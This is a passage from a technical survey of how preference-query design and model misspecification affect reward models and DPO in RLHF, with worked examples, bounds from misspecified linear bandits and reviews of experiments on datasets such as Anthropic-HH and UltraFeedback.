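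Their criterion follows from two approximations. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameter of the policy that maximises the true reward minus the KL penalty, and let $\Delta = \hat\theta - \theta^*$ be the estimation error. The trained policy's shortfall on this objective is $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the optimal policy, and for small errors this is about

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\Delta^\top I(\theta^*)\,\Delta .$$

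Here $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information of the policy. If the policy's log-probabilities are linear in the features, up to a constant for each prompt, $I(\theta)$ is the covariance of the features across the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. A direction in which those responses hardly vary gets almost no weight.

The labels determine how large $\Delta$ is likely to be. Let $g$ be the gradient of the implicit reward difference for a pair, which in the linear case is $\beta$ times the feature difference, and let $\Sigma_D$ be the average of $gg^\top$ under design $D$. The covariance of $\Delta$ after $n$ labels is then of order $\Sigma_D^{+}/n$, where the plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, an inverse that leaves out directions no comparison can identify. Together, these give an expected shortfall of order

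$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I(\theta^*)\,\Sigma_D^{+}\big).$$

Han and colleagues prove an upper bound of this form for DPO. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, averaged over a prior on $\theta^*$, for any method that estimates the policy from the same comparisons. The bounds differ only by constants, so the best design is the one with the smallest trace.

Suppose there are two features, accuracy and tone, and every candidate pair differs by one unit in just one of them. A D-optimal design splits the labels equally. Suppose also that the policy's responses vary independently in the two features, with nine times as much variance in accuracy as in tone. If a share $w$ of the labels goes to accuracy, the trace is proportional to $9/w + 1/(1-w)$. This expression has a minimum of 16 at $w = 3/4$, compared with 20 for the equal split, so the policy's shortfall is a fifth smaller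 for the same labeling budget. With a single feature, there are no other features to shift labels to, and the trace criterion again puts every query on the shortest and longest responses.

The criterion depends on $\theta^*$, which nobody knows before collecting labels, so Han and colleagues substitute the parameter of the reference policy. They prove that this makes the design worse by at most a constant factor, which depends on how far $\theta^*$ is from the reference parameter. The substitution is natural because the KL penalty keeps the trained policy close to the reference policy. However, the weights then reflect what the reference policy tends to write, which may differ from what the trained policy writes.

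### Designing for the right order

A fourth aim is to predict the winner of every pair in the pool. A large error in an estimated reward gap is harmless here if the gap is also large, but even a small error can change the predicted winner when the gap is small. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore object to the D- and G-criteria, which measure the width of the confidence interval for a reward gap but not its location. An interval from 2 to 6, for example, is wide but already settles the winner because it lies entirely above zero.

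For a pair with feature difference $z$, the estimated gap has variance $z^\top H^{-1}z/n$, where $H$ is the full Bradley-Terry information matrix. To get the winner right, the standard error has to be well below the true gap $|z^\top\theta|$. The labels needed for the hardest pair, under the best design, are therefore proportional to

$$\rho^* = \min_{\xi}\,\max_{z}\; \frac{z^\top H(\xi,\theta)^{-1} z}{(z^\top \theta)^2}.$$

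Zhao and Jun give a method that orders every pair correctly with high probability, using a number of labels that grows with $\rho^*$ times logarithmic factors, plus some start-up terms. They also prove a lower bound on the number of labels that any equally reliable method needs, and $\rho^*$ is within a constant factor of that bound if the true reward gaps are bounded. This kind of result is called instance-dependent because $\rho^*$ is small when the problem is easy, whereas a bound like $d/\sqrt{T}$ is for the worst problem.

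Zhao and Jun's method can need far fewer labels than a G-optimal rule. Suppose 100 pairs each isolate one of 100 features, and the reward gap is 1 in 99 of the pairs and 0.1 in the last. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a G-optimal rule needs about $100/0.1^2 = 10{,}000$ labels, because it labels all the pairs almost equally often. A greedy version of Zhao and Jun's method needs about $100 + 1/0.1^2 = 200$. The gaps are unknown at the start, so the method, greedy or not, has to choose later queries based on earlier answers.

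### What the guarantees assume

All of these theorems assume that the model is correct. Mukherjee, Thekumparampil and their colleagues assume a linear reward and Plackett-Luce rankings. Scheid and colleagues assume a linear reward and Bradley-Terry choices. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* makes the same assumptions as Scheid and colleagues, and applies a greedy D-optimal rule to batches of comparisons between an agent's trajectories. Zhao and Jun allow other choice models but work in the realizable setting, where some parameter value reproduces the true preferences exactly. Han and colleagues allow nonlinear policies but also assume that some parameter value gives the optimal policy. They list this as a limitation because it may hold only approximately for large neural networks.

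The result depends heavily on this assumption. In the length example with true reward $x - x^2$, the line fitted to the two end points picks the longest response, whose true reward is 0.25 below the best. The simple regret therefore stays at 0.25 however many labels the developer collects, although it would shrink towards zero under the assumptions of Scheid and colleagues. A method that stops querying pairs once their confidence intervals exclude zero doesn't help here, because the fitted slope soon has a clear sign, and with one feature that sign determines the predicted winner of every pair.

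### Experiments with simulated labels

Most of the experiments can't detect a failure of this kind, because the researchers generated the labels from the model that they then fitted.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested Dope on random vectors and two public datasets. One is Nectar, a collection of questions, each with seven answers from various language models. The other is Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset (Anthropic-HH), which mixes comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness. The table gives the number of queries at which Dope matched the best result of its closest competitors.

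| Data | Questions × answers | Features | Closest competitors | Dope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 400 × 4 | 36 | 100 | 60 |
| Nectar | 2,000 × 5 | 100 | 500 | 150 |
| Anthropic-HH | 2,000 × 2 | 36 | 1,000 | 300 |

Uniform sampling was among the closest competitors on the random vectors and on Anthropic-HH. On Nectar the closest was APO, an adaptive method that keeps querying the most uncertain pair. Saving more than two thirds of the labels is a substantial gain, but the labels for the two real datasets were simulated. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a linear Plackett-Luce model to the recorded preferences and drew new labels from it. The vectors still came from real questions and answers, but the new labels left out anything in the real preferences that a linear reward couldn't express.

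Thekumparampil and colleagues' experiments were even further from real preferences, because they drew $\theta$ at random. They used Nectar and two search collections, BEIR-COVID and TREC-DL, in which each question has 100 candidate answers, and they reduced each question-answer pair to 100 features. With 100 to 1,000 queries, DopeWolfe ranked the answers better than uniform sampling and a clustering method on all three datasets. It also beat a second clustering method on the two search collections, but that method needed too much memory to run on Nectar. DopeWolfe reduced the number of queries needed on Nectar by about a factor of ten. For the same number of queries, rankings of three answers gave better results than pairs, although the $K^6$ in the earlier bound might suggest the opposite.

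In synthetic tests, Han and colleagues compared their trace design with uniform sampling and with a rule close to common practice, which draws both responses in proportion to their probability under the reference policy. The trace design did best, and the version using the reference parameter did almost as well as one given the true $\theta^*$. The common-practice rule did worst. In the simpler of the two settings, with a separate parameter for each response, it hardly improved with more labels, presumably because it kept comparing the same few likely responses. This is good evidence that careless sampling wastes labels, but again, a Bradley-Terry model of the form the design assumes generated every label.

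### Experiments with other labels

BEIR-COVID and TREC-DL also contain real relevance rankings of all 100 answers to a question, and Thekumparampil and colleagues ran a second experiment with these. DopeWolfe beat uniform sampling at every list length they tried. The score counts wrongly ordered pairs among all 100 answers, including answers that no query covered, so widespread errors on those answers would have raised it. The researchers switched from a 384-dimensional embedding to a richer one with 1,024 dimensions so that the features could capture the true ranking, which they call a realizable ranking problem. The experiment therefore shows that the design works with real rankings when the features are good enough, but not whether it works when they aren't.

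In their first language-model experiment, Han and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, an older and fairly small model, to write positive film reviews using the IMDb collection, with a sentiment classifier in place of human judgments. In one version, they generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and selected 175 of the resulting pairs for comparison. In another, they generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts and selected one of the 28 possible pairs per prompt. The trace design gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than the baseline in both versions, over 30 repetitions of the first and 80 of the second.

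This is a fairer test of a wrong model. The design came from a linear approximation based on the network's last-token representation, but training adjusted the whole network, and there was no reason to expect the classifier's scores to be linear in those features. The design still helped, but with only 175 labels, the main source of error is probably variance, which the design reduces. Bias from a wrong model matters more as the number of labels grows.

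The second experiment used 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic-HH that people had already labelled. Han and colleagues selected 80,400 or 96,480 of them and used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on the selection. GPT-4.1 then compared the model's answers with the ones that annotators had preferred. The model trained on the selected data had the higher win rate at all three sampling temperatures, with 500 test prompts at each.

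Two features of the set-up limit what we can conclude from this result. The baseline used the first comparisons in the dataset, not a random sample. If the file groups helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately, its first half could contain mostly one kind, and some of the gain would then come from mixing the two. The baseline in the first IMDb test was also chosen this way, using the first 175 comparisons, though there is less reason to worry about it. The budgets are also very large. Han and colleagues reduced the features to 128 dimensions, for which an optimal design never needs more than about 8,300 distinct pairs. They sampled without replacement and labelled at least half of the pool, so their training data couldn't concentrate on a few extreme comparisons the way the theory predicts. The experiment supports the trace criterion as a way to choose which half of a dataset to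 keep, but it hardly tests for blind spots.

Zhao and Jun used the human labels in Anthropic-HH with much smaller batches. They trained only a linear reward on frozen embeddings from Gemma 2, an open model from Google, which is close to the setting of the theory. Each round added 50 labels, and they averaged the accuracy on held-out comparisons over 50 random splits of the data. Their greedy method did best. D-optimal design did well at first but improved little after that.

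Zhao and Jun attribute the stall to D-optimal design not using the answers it collects. A wrong linear model could also contribute, because the early, extreme comparisons quickly determine the weights, and after that most of the remaining error is bias. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Repeating it on the same pairs with labels simulated from the fitted linear model would help, because misspecification couldn't cause a stall there.

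Average accuracy is also a poor way to find blind spots. In the length example, the line fitted to the two end points picks the better response in 87.5% of random pairs, because it is wrong only when the two lengths add up to more than 1. A line fitted to random pairs also slopes upwards, so it has the same accuracy. But both lines rank the longest response first, while the best response has a length half-way between the middle and the top of the range.

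Another of Zhao and Jun's experiments is closer to how developers use reward models. For each of 1,000 new prompts, they used the trained reward to pick the best of eight responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another open model, and used two larger reward models to judge the picks. The greedy method beat all five alternatives on average at each of three labelling budgets, with both judges. Its lead over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. So even with real preferences and a linear reward, D-optimal data led to fairly good picks among eight ordinary responses. However, training a policy against the reward involves a much harder search for high scores than picking one response from eight.

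## What does the fitted reward converge to when the model is wrong?

As labels accumulate, the fitted reward converges to a limit that depends on the query design if the assumed model is wrong. If the model is right and the queries can identify its parameters, the limit gives the true reward differences, whichever queries the developer chose.

### A projection weighted by the design

Take one pair of responses, $y$ and $y'$, and let $\omega$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$. A reward model $r$ predicts the share $q = \sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$. With many labels on this pair, the average loss per label is

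$$-\omega\log q - (1-\omega)\log(1-q) \;=\; H(\omega) + \mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy $H(\omega) = -\omega\log\omega - (1-\omega)\log(1-\omega)$ measures how much annotators disagree. The KL divergence is zero only when $q = \omega$.

Now let the design give pair $i$ a share $\xi_i$ of the labels. Averaging over pairs gives the decomposition that Pukdee and colleagues prove:

$$L(r) \;=\; C + \sum_i \xi_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega_i\,\|\,q_i(r)\big), \qquad C = \sum_i \xi_i H(\omega_i).$$

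The constant $C$ doesn't depend on $r$, so fitting the reward model minimises the weighted average of the divergences. Statisticians call this a projection. The fitted reward is the member of the model class closest to the truth, and the design determines how closeness is measured.

A pair with weight zero adds nothing to the loss, however badly the model predicts it. In the length example, the line fitted to the two end points gives the longest response a 73% chance of beating the response at $x = 0$, when the true probability is 50%. If annotators compared those two responses, the mistake would add 0.12 to the loss on each comparison. The end-point design doesn't include this comparison, so the loss is exactly $C$, the lowest possible value. Reweighting the data afterwards can't help with this pair, because it has no labels.

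With a linear reward and feature differences $z_i$, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$\sum_i \xi_i\,(q_i - \omega_i)\,z_i = 0.$$

The fitted model doesn't have to be right about any pair. Its errors only have to cancel across the pairs in the design.

### A separate score for every response

Dropping the features and giving each response its own score removes the dependence on sampling if people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al., 2024) shows that the fitted scores still depend on the sampling when people don't choose that way.

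They suppose that the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from a distribution $\pi$ and collects unlimited labels. Let $P(y \succ y')$ be the true probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. The best Bradley-Terry reward then satisfies, for every response $y$ that $\pi$ can produce,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[P(y\succ y')\big].$$

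The fitted model gets each response's average win rate against $\pi$ right, but it may be wrong about individual opponents. Munos and colleagues prove that if the best fit is wrong about some pair, another distribution over the same responses has a different best-fitting reward.

Suppose the fitted reward gives the wrong win rate for $y$ against $y'$. Now suppose we halve the probability of sampling every response except $y'$ and move the freed probability to $y'$. Before the change, the true and modelled win rates of $y$ agreed on average. The new average puts more weight on $y'$, where the two rates disagree, so they no longer agree on average and the old reward can't be the best fit to the new data.

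In the earlier example of circular preferences, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, and equal sampling gives all three the same reward. Suppose instead that half of the sampled responses are C and a quarter each are A and B. If a response drawn against itself counts as half a win, the average win rates become 46% for A, 54% for B and 50% for C. The fitted rewards are about $-0.17$, $0.17$ and $0$, so the model ranks B above A although two thirds of annotators prefer A to B. Oversampling A would put C first, and oversampling B would put A first.

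The fitted rewards rank responses by average win rate because a response's modelled win rate rises with its reward. Voting theorists call this average a Borda score. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), crediting Siththaranjan and colleagues, notes that as the KL penalty weakens, RLHF puts all of the policy's probability on the response with the highest Borda score. In the circular example, the sampling alone would then decide which response users see.

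Optimal designs choose the two responses in a pair together rather than independently, so this rule doesn't apply to them directly. Each response's modelled win rate then matches its true win rate against the opponents the design gave it, and a mediocre response can get a high reward if those opponents are weak.

Munos and colleagues propose learning a preference model, which takes two responses as input and predicts which one is preferred. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, its predictions don't depend on how often each pair appears, as long as the pair appears at all.

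### A cubic reward and three designs

The effect of the design is easy to calculate with a single feature. Let the true reward be $r(x) = 2x^3 - x$ for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. It rises from $-1$ at $x = -1$ to about $0.27$ at $x = -0.41$, falls to about $-0.27$ at $x = 0.41$, and then rises to $1$ at $x = 1$. The developer fits a straight line $\theta x$.

Least squares on the reward differences is simpler than the logistic fit. The fitted slope is

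$$\theta = \frac{\sum_i \xi_i\, d_i^2\, s_i}{\sum_i \xi_i\, d_i^2},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance between the two responses in pair $i$ and $s_i$ is the slope of the straight line joining their true rewards. For this cubic, the pair $(x_1, x_2)$ has $s = 2(x_1^2 + x_1x_2 + x_2^2) - 1$. The fit is thus an average of these slopes, with weights that depend on how often annotators see each pair and on the square of the distance.

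| Pairs compared | Fitted slope | Response ranked first | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only $(-1, 1)$ | 1 | $x = 1$ | 1 (best) |
| Both drawn uniformly from the interval | 0.2 | $x = 1$ | 1 (best) |
| Both very close to 0 | $-1$ | $x = -1$ | $-1$ (worst) |

For uniform pairs, the formula reduces to the covariance of $r(x)$ and $x$ divided by the variance of $x$, which is $(2/5 - 1/3)/(1/3) = 0.2$.

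The slopes from the three designs don't even have the same sign, and none is correct, because the reward isn't a straight line. The end-point design happens to rank the best response first here, but it gets the middle wrong. People prefer the response at $x = -0.4$ to the one at $x = 0.4$ in 63% of comparisons, while the line predicts 31%.

A logistic fit to the choices leaves the slopes for the first and last designs unchanged, because each design effectively has only one slope to match. For uniform pairs, the slope is about 0.185 instead of 0.2, because the logistic function treats large and small reward gaps differently. The fitted slope still depends on the design.

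Because the fit weights comparisons by squared distance, it is also hard to correct by adding a few comparisons in the middle. Suppose the developer splits the labels equally between $(-1, 1)$ and $(-0.1, 0.1)$. The slope for the close pair is $-0.98$, but its squared distance is a hundredth of the wide pair's, so the least-squares slope is still $0.98$. The close pair would need more than 99% of the labels to make the slope negative.

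The same thing can happen when DPO trains a policy directly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO also projects the true reward onto the rewards that the policy class can represent, weighting each pair of responses by the number of times it was compared. In the paper's example, three responses have true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, and the rewards it can represent have the form $(\alpha, -\alpha, 0)$.

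If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO learns $\alpha \approx 1$ and makes the first response the most likely, even though the second is best. With $\beta = 1$, the policy's average true reward falls from 1 to about 0.85. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and second, DPO learns $\alpha \approx -0.5$ and correctly favours the second.

The reference policy in this example gives each response a probability of one third, so none is rare. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that good coverage of the responses isn't enough for DPO to find the best policy. Only the policy class is too small here, so a separate reward model with a free score for each response would have avoided the problem, provided the comparisons linked all three responses.

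### When spreading the queries changes nothing

If developers spread their queries out, the fit changes for the cubic but may not change for the quadratic reward $x - x^2$.

Here the slope between two responses is $s = 1 - (x_1 + x_2)$. A design is symmetric if it shows each pair $(x_1, x_2)$ as often as its mirror image $(-x_1, -x_2)$. A pair and its mirror image have the same distance between responses and opposite values of $x_1 + x_2$, so these sums cancel from the average. Every symmetric design therefore gives a least-squares slope of exactly 1, whether annotators compare the two end points, uniform random pairs or pairs close to 0. The logistic fit gives a slightly lower slope for uniform pairs, about 0.95.

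A cautious developer who replaced the end-point design with uniform pairs would therefore need six times as many labels for the same precision and would end up with nearly the same reward model.

The spread data contain evidence of the error, in pairs like $(0, 1)$ that the line predicts badly, but a straight-line fit averages this evidence away. Using it requires looking at the residuals or adding an $x^2$ term. With that term, the reward fitted to uniform pairs converges to the true reward as labels accumulate. End-point comparisons can't be used to estimate its coefficient, because $x^2$ is the same at both ends.

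Covering every response isn't enough either. Suppose a design uses every length but always compares a response $x$ with its mirror image $-x$. The $x^2$ terms cancel within each comparison, so every observed preference agrees with the line $\theta = 1$ and the data contain no sign of the curve. A developer has to check which differences the pairs cover, as well as which responses they include.

Pukdee and colleagues built a similar case in which the choice model was wrong. They simulated preferences that followed Bradley-Terry exactly, then picked cycles of three responses and made A more likely to beat B, B more likely to beat C, and C more likely to beat A. They chose the sizes of these changes so that each response's gains and losses cancelled. After 131,072 comparisons, the fitted rewards were close to the original rewards with or without the cycles, so the rewards alone did not reveal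 the problem. But the average error in the predicted preferences for individual pairs was 6.6 percentage points with the cycles and 2.8 without.

Gopalan and colleagues enlarge the model instead. Their method, AuxDPO, adds a free offset to the reward of each response in the dataset and penalizes offsets that would change which policy is best near the reference policy. They used it to train Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The trained model correctly answered 39% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The score was 27% after ordinary DPO and 25% before either method. This suggests that misspecification matters in practice, although the extra variables may also help for other reasons. The offsets exist only for responses in the dataset, so they provide no direct information about responses nobody compared.

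### Rankings and the sets shown

When annotators rank $K$ responses, the developer also decides which responses appear together. The same algebra gives the Plackett-Luce loss as

$$L(r) = C + \sum_S \xi_S\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_S\,\|\,Q_S(r)\big),$$

where $P_S$ is the true distribution over rankings of the set $S$ and $Q_S(r)$ is the one that the model predicts. Sets that nobody ranks contribute nothing.

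If the model is right, the choice of sets affects only the precision of the fitted rewards. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (Han and Xu, 2023) shows that a developer can break each ranking into pairs, treat the pairs as independent Bradley-Terry comparisons, and still recover the true rewards in the limit, provided the sets link all the responses. It also shows that this fit makes each response's predicted average rank equal its observed average rank over the sets in which it appeared. If the model is wrong, a different collection of sets gives different averages and so can give different rewards.

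For example, the cubic's values at $-1$, $0$ and $1$ are $-1$, $0$ and $1$, which lie on a line of slope 1. Its values at $-0.5$, $0$ and $0.5$ are $0.25$, $0$ and $-0.25$, which lie on a line of slope $-0.5$. A rising line therefore perfectly fits the data from annotators who rank the first three responses, while a falling line perfectly fits the data from those who rank the second three. Including the response at $0$, in the middle of the range, didn't help in either case.

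Plackett-Luce also assumes that the relative popularity of two responses stays the same whatever else is in the set. Near-duplicate responses violate this assumption, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) gives an example in which people choose among three options with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, the first option must beat the second 89% of the time when people see only those two. In a more general model, where each option can make the others more or less attractive, any win rate is possible.

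Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from sets of a single size cannot determine all the parameters of that model. A developer who always asks for rankings of four therefore can't rely on the resulting choices alone to predict how people would choose between two. Varying the size of the sets helps, but not if different annotators see different sets. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) shows that without information about the people choosing, we cannot tell whether the other options influenced their choices or whether people with different tastes received different sets.

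### Connectivity and margins

The comparisons also have to link the responses well enough to make the limit unique. Suppose each response has its own score, and annotators compare responses within two groups but never across them. Adding 10 to every score in one group leaves the loss unchanged, so the data cannot determine which group is better. Reward modelling is close to this case because most responses appear in only one comparison, as Sun and colleagues note, so the assumed features have to provide the links.

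Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call connectivity. For any two rewards in the model class, they compare the average squared difference between the rewards on the training pairs with the same average on the pairs the developer will use the model on. Connectivity is the smallest possible ratio of the first average to the second. If it is near zero, two rewards can agree almost perfectly on the training pairs and still disagree on the pairs the developer will use. The paper's bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to connectivity.

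The other quantity in the analysis is the margin, the true reward gap between two responses. An error smaller than the margin can't change the predicted winner, so a somewhat misspecified model can still rank pairs with large margins correctly.

To test these ideas on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained four linear rewards on frozen Llama embeddings, each with 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. They tested all four rewards on UltraFeedback pairs that a stronger reward model had relabelled.

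| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but beats the two datasets that emphasise safety, which fits the idea that its comparisons cover more of what the test requires. However, PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of Anthropic-HH and does no worse. There are only four datasets, and they also differ in who labelled them and how, so the evidence that connectivity matters is suggestive at best.

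High connectivity doesn't protect against a wrong model, because it is defined using only rewards inside the model class. In the one-feature setting, connectivity is the average squared distance between the compared responses divided by the same average for the test pairs. If the test pairs are uniform, a uniform design has connectivity 1 and the end-point design has connectivity $4/(2/3) = 6$, the highest possible.

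For a misspecified model, the bound in Pukdee and colleagues' paper has two extra terms that don't shrink with more labels. The first is the prediction error on the compared pairs, which is less harmful when connectivity is high. The second is the limiting reward's error on the test pairs, which connectivity doesn't reduce. With the end-point design and the true reward $x - x^2$, the first term is zero because the line fits the only compared pair exactly. For the second, the root-mean-square error in the reward gap over uniform test pairs is 0.42, nearly half the typical true gap of 0.92.

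## How large can the error be on responses that were never compared?

The errors in the length examples were easy to calculate because we chose the true reward. A developer doesn't know the true reward, so any limit on the hidden error has to come from an assumption about how far the true reward is from the model class. The usual assumption is that some reward in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward for every response. The smallest such $\varepsilon$ is the misspecification level. For $r(x) = x - x^2$ and straight lines with a constant, the level is 0.5, which is the maximum error of the line $x - 0.5$, and no line has a smaller maximum error.

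The fitted reward can be much further from the truth than $\varepsilon$. How much further depends on the number of features, which responses have labels, and where the developer uses the reward. Ratings are the simplest case.

### A bound that grows with the square root of the number of features

Lattimore and colleagues consider a developer who queries a few responses, fits a linear reward by least squares, and picks the response with the highest predicted reward. They prove that with their near-optimal design, the true reward of the picked response is within about $2\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$ of the best.

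The proof is short. Write the true reward of response $i$ as $r_i = \phi_i\cdot\theta + \Delta_i$, where the departure $\Delta_i$ is at most $\varepsilon$ in size, and ignore noise. The departures at the queried responses shift the fitted weights by

$$\hat\theta - \theta = M^{-1}\sum_i \xi_i\,\Delta_i\,\phi_i .$$

For any response $b$, queried or not, the prediction therefore moves by

$$|\phi_b\cdot(\hat\theta-\theta)| \;\le\; \varepsilon\sum_i \xi_i\,|\phi_b^\top M^{-1}\phi_i| \;\le\; \varepsilon\sqrt{\phi_b^\top M^{-1}\phi_b} \;\le\; \varepsilon\sqrt{2d}.$$

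The second inequality holds because an average is never larger than the corresponding root mean square. The third follows from the near-optimal design's guarantee, which comes from the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem. The response's own departure can add another $\varepsilon$, so every prediction is within $\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$ of the truth. The final factor of 2 arises because the developer may overrate the picked response and underrate the best one, each by that much.

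A design with a low G-criterion value therefore also limits how much small departures from the model at the queried responses can distort predictions elsewhere. Noisy ratings add a variance term to the bound, which shrinks as more labels are collected, but the $\varepsilon$ term remains.

The table gives the bound when true rewards lie on a scale of width 1.

| Misspecification level | 10 features | 100 features | 1,000 features |
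|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.51 | 4.57 |

With 100 features and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the developer loses at most 0.30. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 1.51, which is uninformative because it exceeds the whole scale. Adding features usually lowers $\varepsilon$ but raises $\sqrt{d}$. For the 128 features that Han and colleagues used, the bound is $34\varepsilon$, so it is informative only if a linear reward is accurate to within about 0.03 everywhere.

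Actual errors can be much smaller than the bound. The largest value, over all responses, of the sum in the middle of the proof is a version of the Lebesgue constant. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) credits Maran and Szepesvári (2025) with showing that this constant determines exactly how much least squares amplifies misspecification. For a straight line rated at its two ends, the constant is 1, compared with $\sqrt{2}$ in the bound. For a quadratic rated at $-1$, $0$ and $1$, it is 1.25, compared with $\sqrt{3}$. A line fitted to the two ends is therefore never off by more than $2\varepsilon$. With $r(x) = x - x^2$ that limit is 1, and the error at $x = 0$ reaches it.

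The $\sqrt d$ also requires the departures' effects on a prediction to add up instead of partly cancelling. A saturated D-optimal design splits its labels equally among the $d$ queried responses. If the departures at those responses have random signs, the same algebra shows that they move a prediction by at most $\varepsilon$ in root mean square, however many features there are.

### Why a few queries can't do much better

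Since some linear reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth everywhere, a better method might find a response within, say, $2\varepsilon$ of the best. Lattimore and colleagues show that finding one can take an enormous number of queries, using an argument adapted from Du and colleagues.

In a space with many dimensions, we can find a huge number of unit vectors that are all nearly at right angles to one another. Let these be the features of the candidate responses. One secret response has a reward of $\delta$, and all the others have a reward of 0. Now set the weights $\theta$ to $\delta$ times the secret response's features. This linear reward gives the secret response exactly $\delta$, and it gives every other response $\delta$ times a small inner product, which is at most $\varepsilon$ if the vectors are close enough to perpendicular. So the true reward is within $\varepsilon$ of linear.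 But a query on any wrong response returns 0 and rules out only that response, so the developer has to search through about half the candidates on average. For some sets of features, the expected number of queries needed to guarantee a loss below $\delta$ is therefore at least

$$\tfrac12\exp\!\left(\frac{d-1}{8}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\Big)^2\right).$$

With 1,000 features and $\delta = 2\varepsilon$, that is about $2\times10^{13}$ queries. With 100 features it is only 11, so the result matters mainly for large $d$. If the developer accepts a loss of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, the exponent falls to about 1/8 and the bound is no longer an obstacle. Lattimore and colleagues point out that not every set of features is this hard. Random directions in a high-dimensional space have a fair chance of being nearly perpendicular, but real responses to a prompt resemble one another, and their features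 are correlated.

Two further conditions make the problem easier. The first is a large gap in reward between the best option and the next best. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* that if $\varepsilon$ is below roughly this gap divided by $\sqrt d$, their algorithm's total loss stays bounded with high probability, however long it runs. Above that threshold, some problems can't be learned efficiently. A language model can usually produce many responses of almost equal quality, so the gap is often tiny, although choosing the second-best response then does little harm.

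The other is sparsity, where only $s$ of the $d$ features affect the reward. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (Dong and Yang, 2023) shows that a loss of order $\varepsilon$ is then possible with a number of queries that grows like $(d/\varepsilon)^s$. For $d = 1{,}000$, $s = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this bound is over a trillion queries, ignoring constants. The paper also gives a method that needs far fewer queries and has a loss of order $s\varepsilon$. In this example, that reduces the factor from 45 to 3.

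### One response that breaks the pattern

The developers so far either chose their queries in advance or searched for a hidden response with no clues. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) proves that even a learner who keeps adjusting to the answers can fail to notice a departure from linearity, even when only one option departs from it.

In a linear bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several arms and receives a noisy reward whose average is assumed to be linear in the arm's $d$ features. Regret is the total reward lost over $T$ rounds by not always picking the best arm. Good algorithms keep regret to about $d\sqrt T$ on every linear problem, so the average loss per round shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Ghosh and colleagues show that any algorithm with this guarantee has regret proportional to $T$ on some problem where a single arm's reward doesn't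 fit the linear model.

The argument starts from a linear problem with about $\sqrt T$ arms, most of them clearly worse than the best. To keep its regret near $\sqrt T$, the algorithm can pick the worse arms only about $\sqrt T$ times in total. This averages to a roughly constant number of picks per arm, so at least one of them is picked only a few times, however long the run is. If we raise that arm's reward until it is the best, the algorithm gets evidence of the change only when it picks that arm, and a few noisy rewards aren't enough to detect it reliably. With a fixed probability, the algorithm behaves as it did before and loses a fixed amount on almost every round.

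Suppose there are a million rounds and 1,000 worse arms, and the algorithm picks those arms in a total of 5,000 rounds. Then at least one of them is picked at most five times. If that arm's reward rises to 0.2 above the former best and the algorithm still rarely picks it, the loss is about 200,000.

Which arm gets neglected depends on the algorithm and the number of rounds, so no single problem makes every algorithm fail. But the theorem applies to every efficient algorithm, because an algorithm must neglect some arm to be efficient on linear problems. A fixed optimal design is a more extreme case because it collects no labels for most responses, so their true rewards have no effect on the fitted reward.

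Sampling every option doesn't necessarily help either. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that OFUL, a standard linear bandit algorithm, can have regret proportional to the number of rounds $T$ with only two arms and one feature, which equals 1 for the first arm and 2 for the second. Suppose the average rewards are $-1$ and $-0.5$. Any weight fitted to these rewards is negative, which makes the second arm look twice as bad as the first when it is actually better. The algorithm therefore settles on the first arm and loses an average of 0.5 per round.

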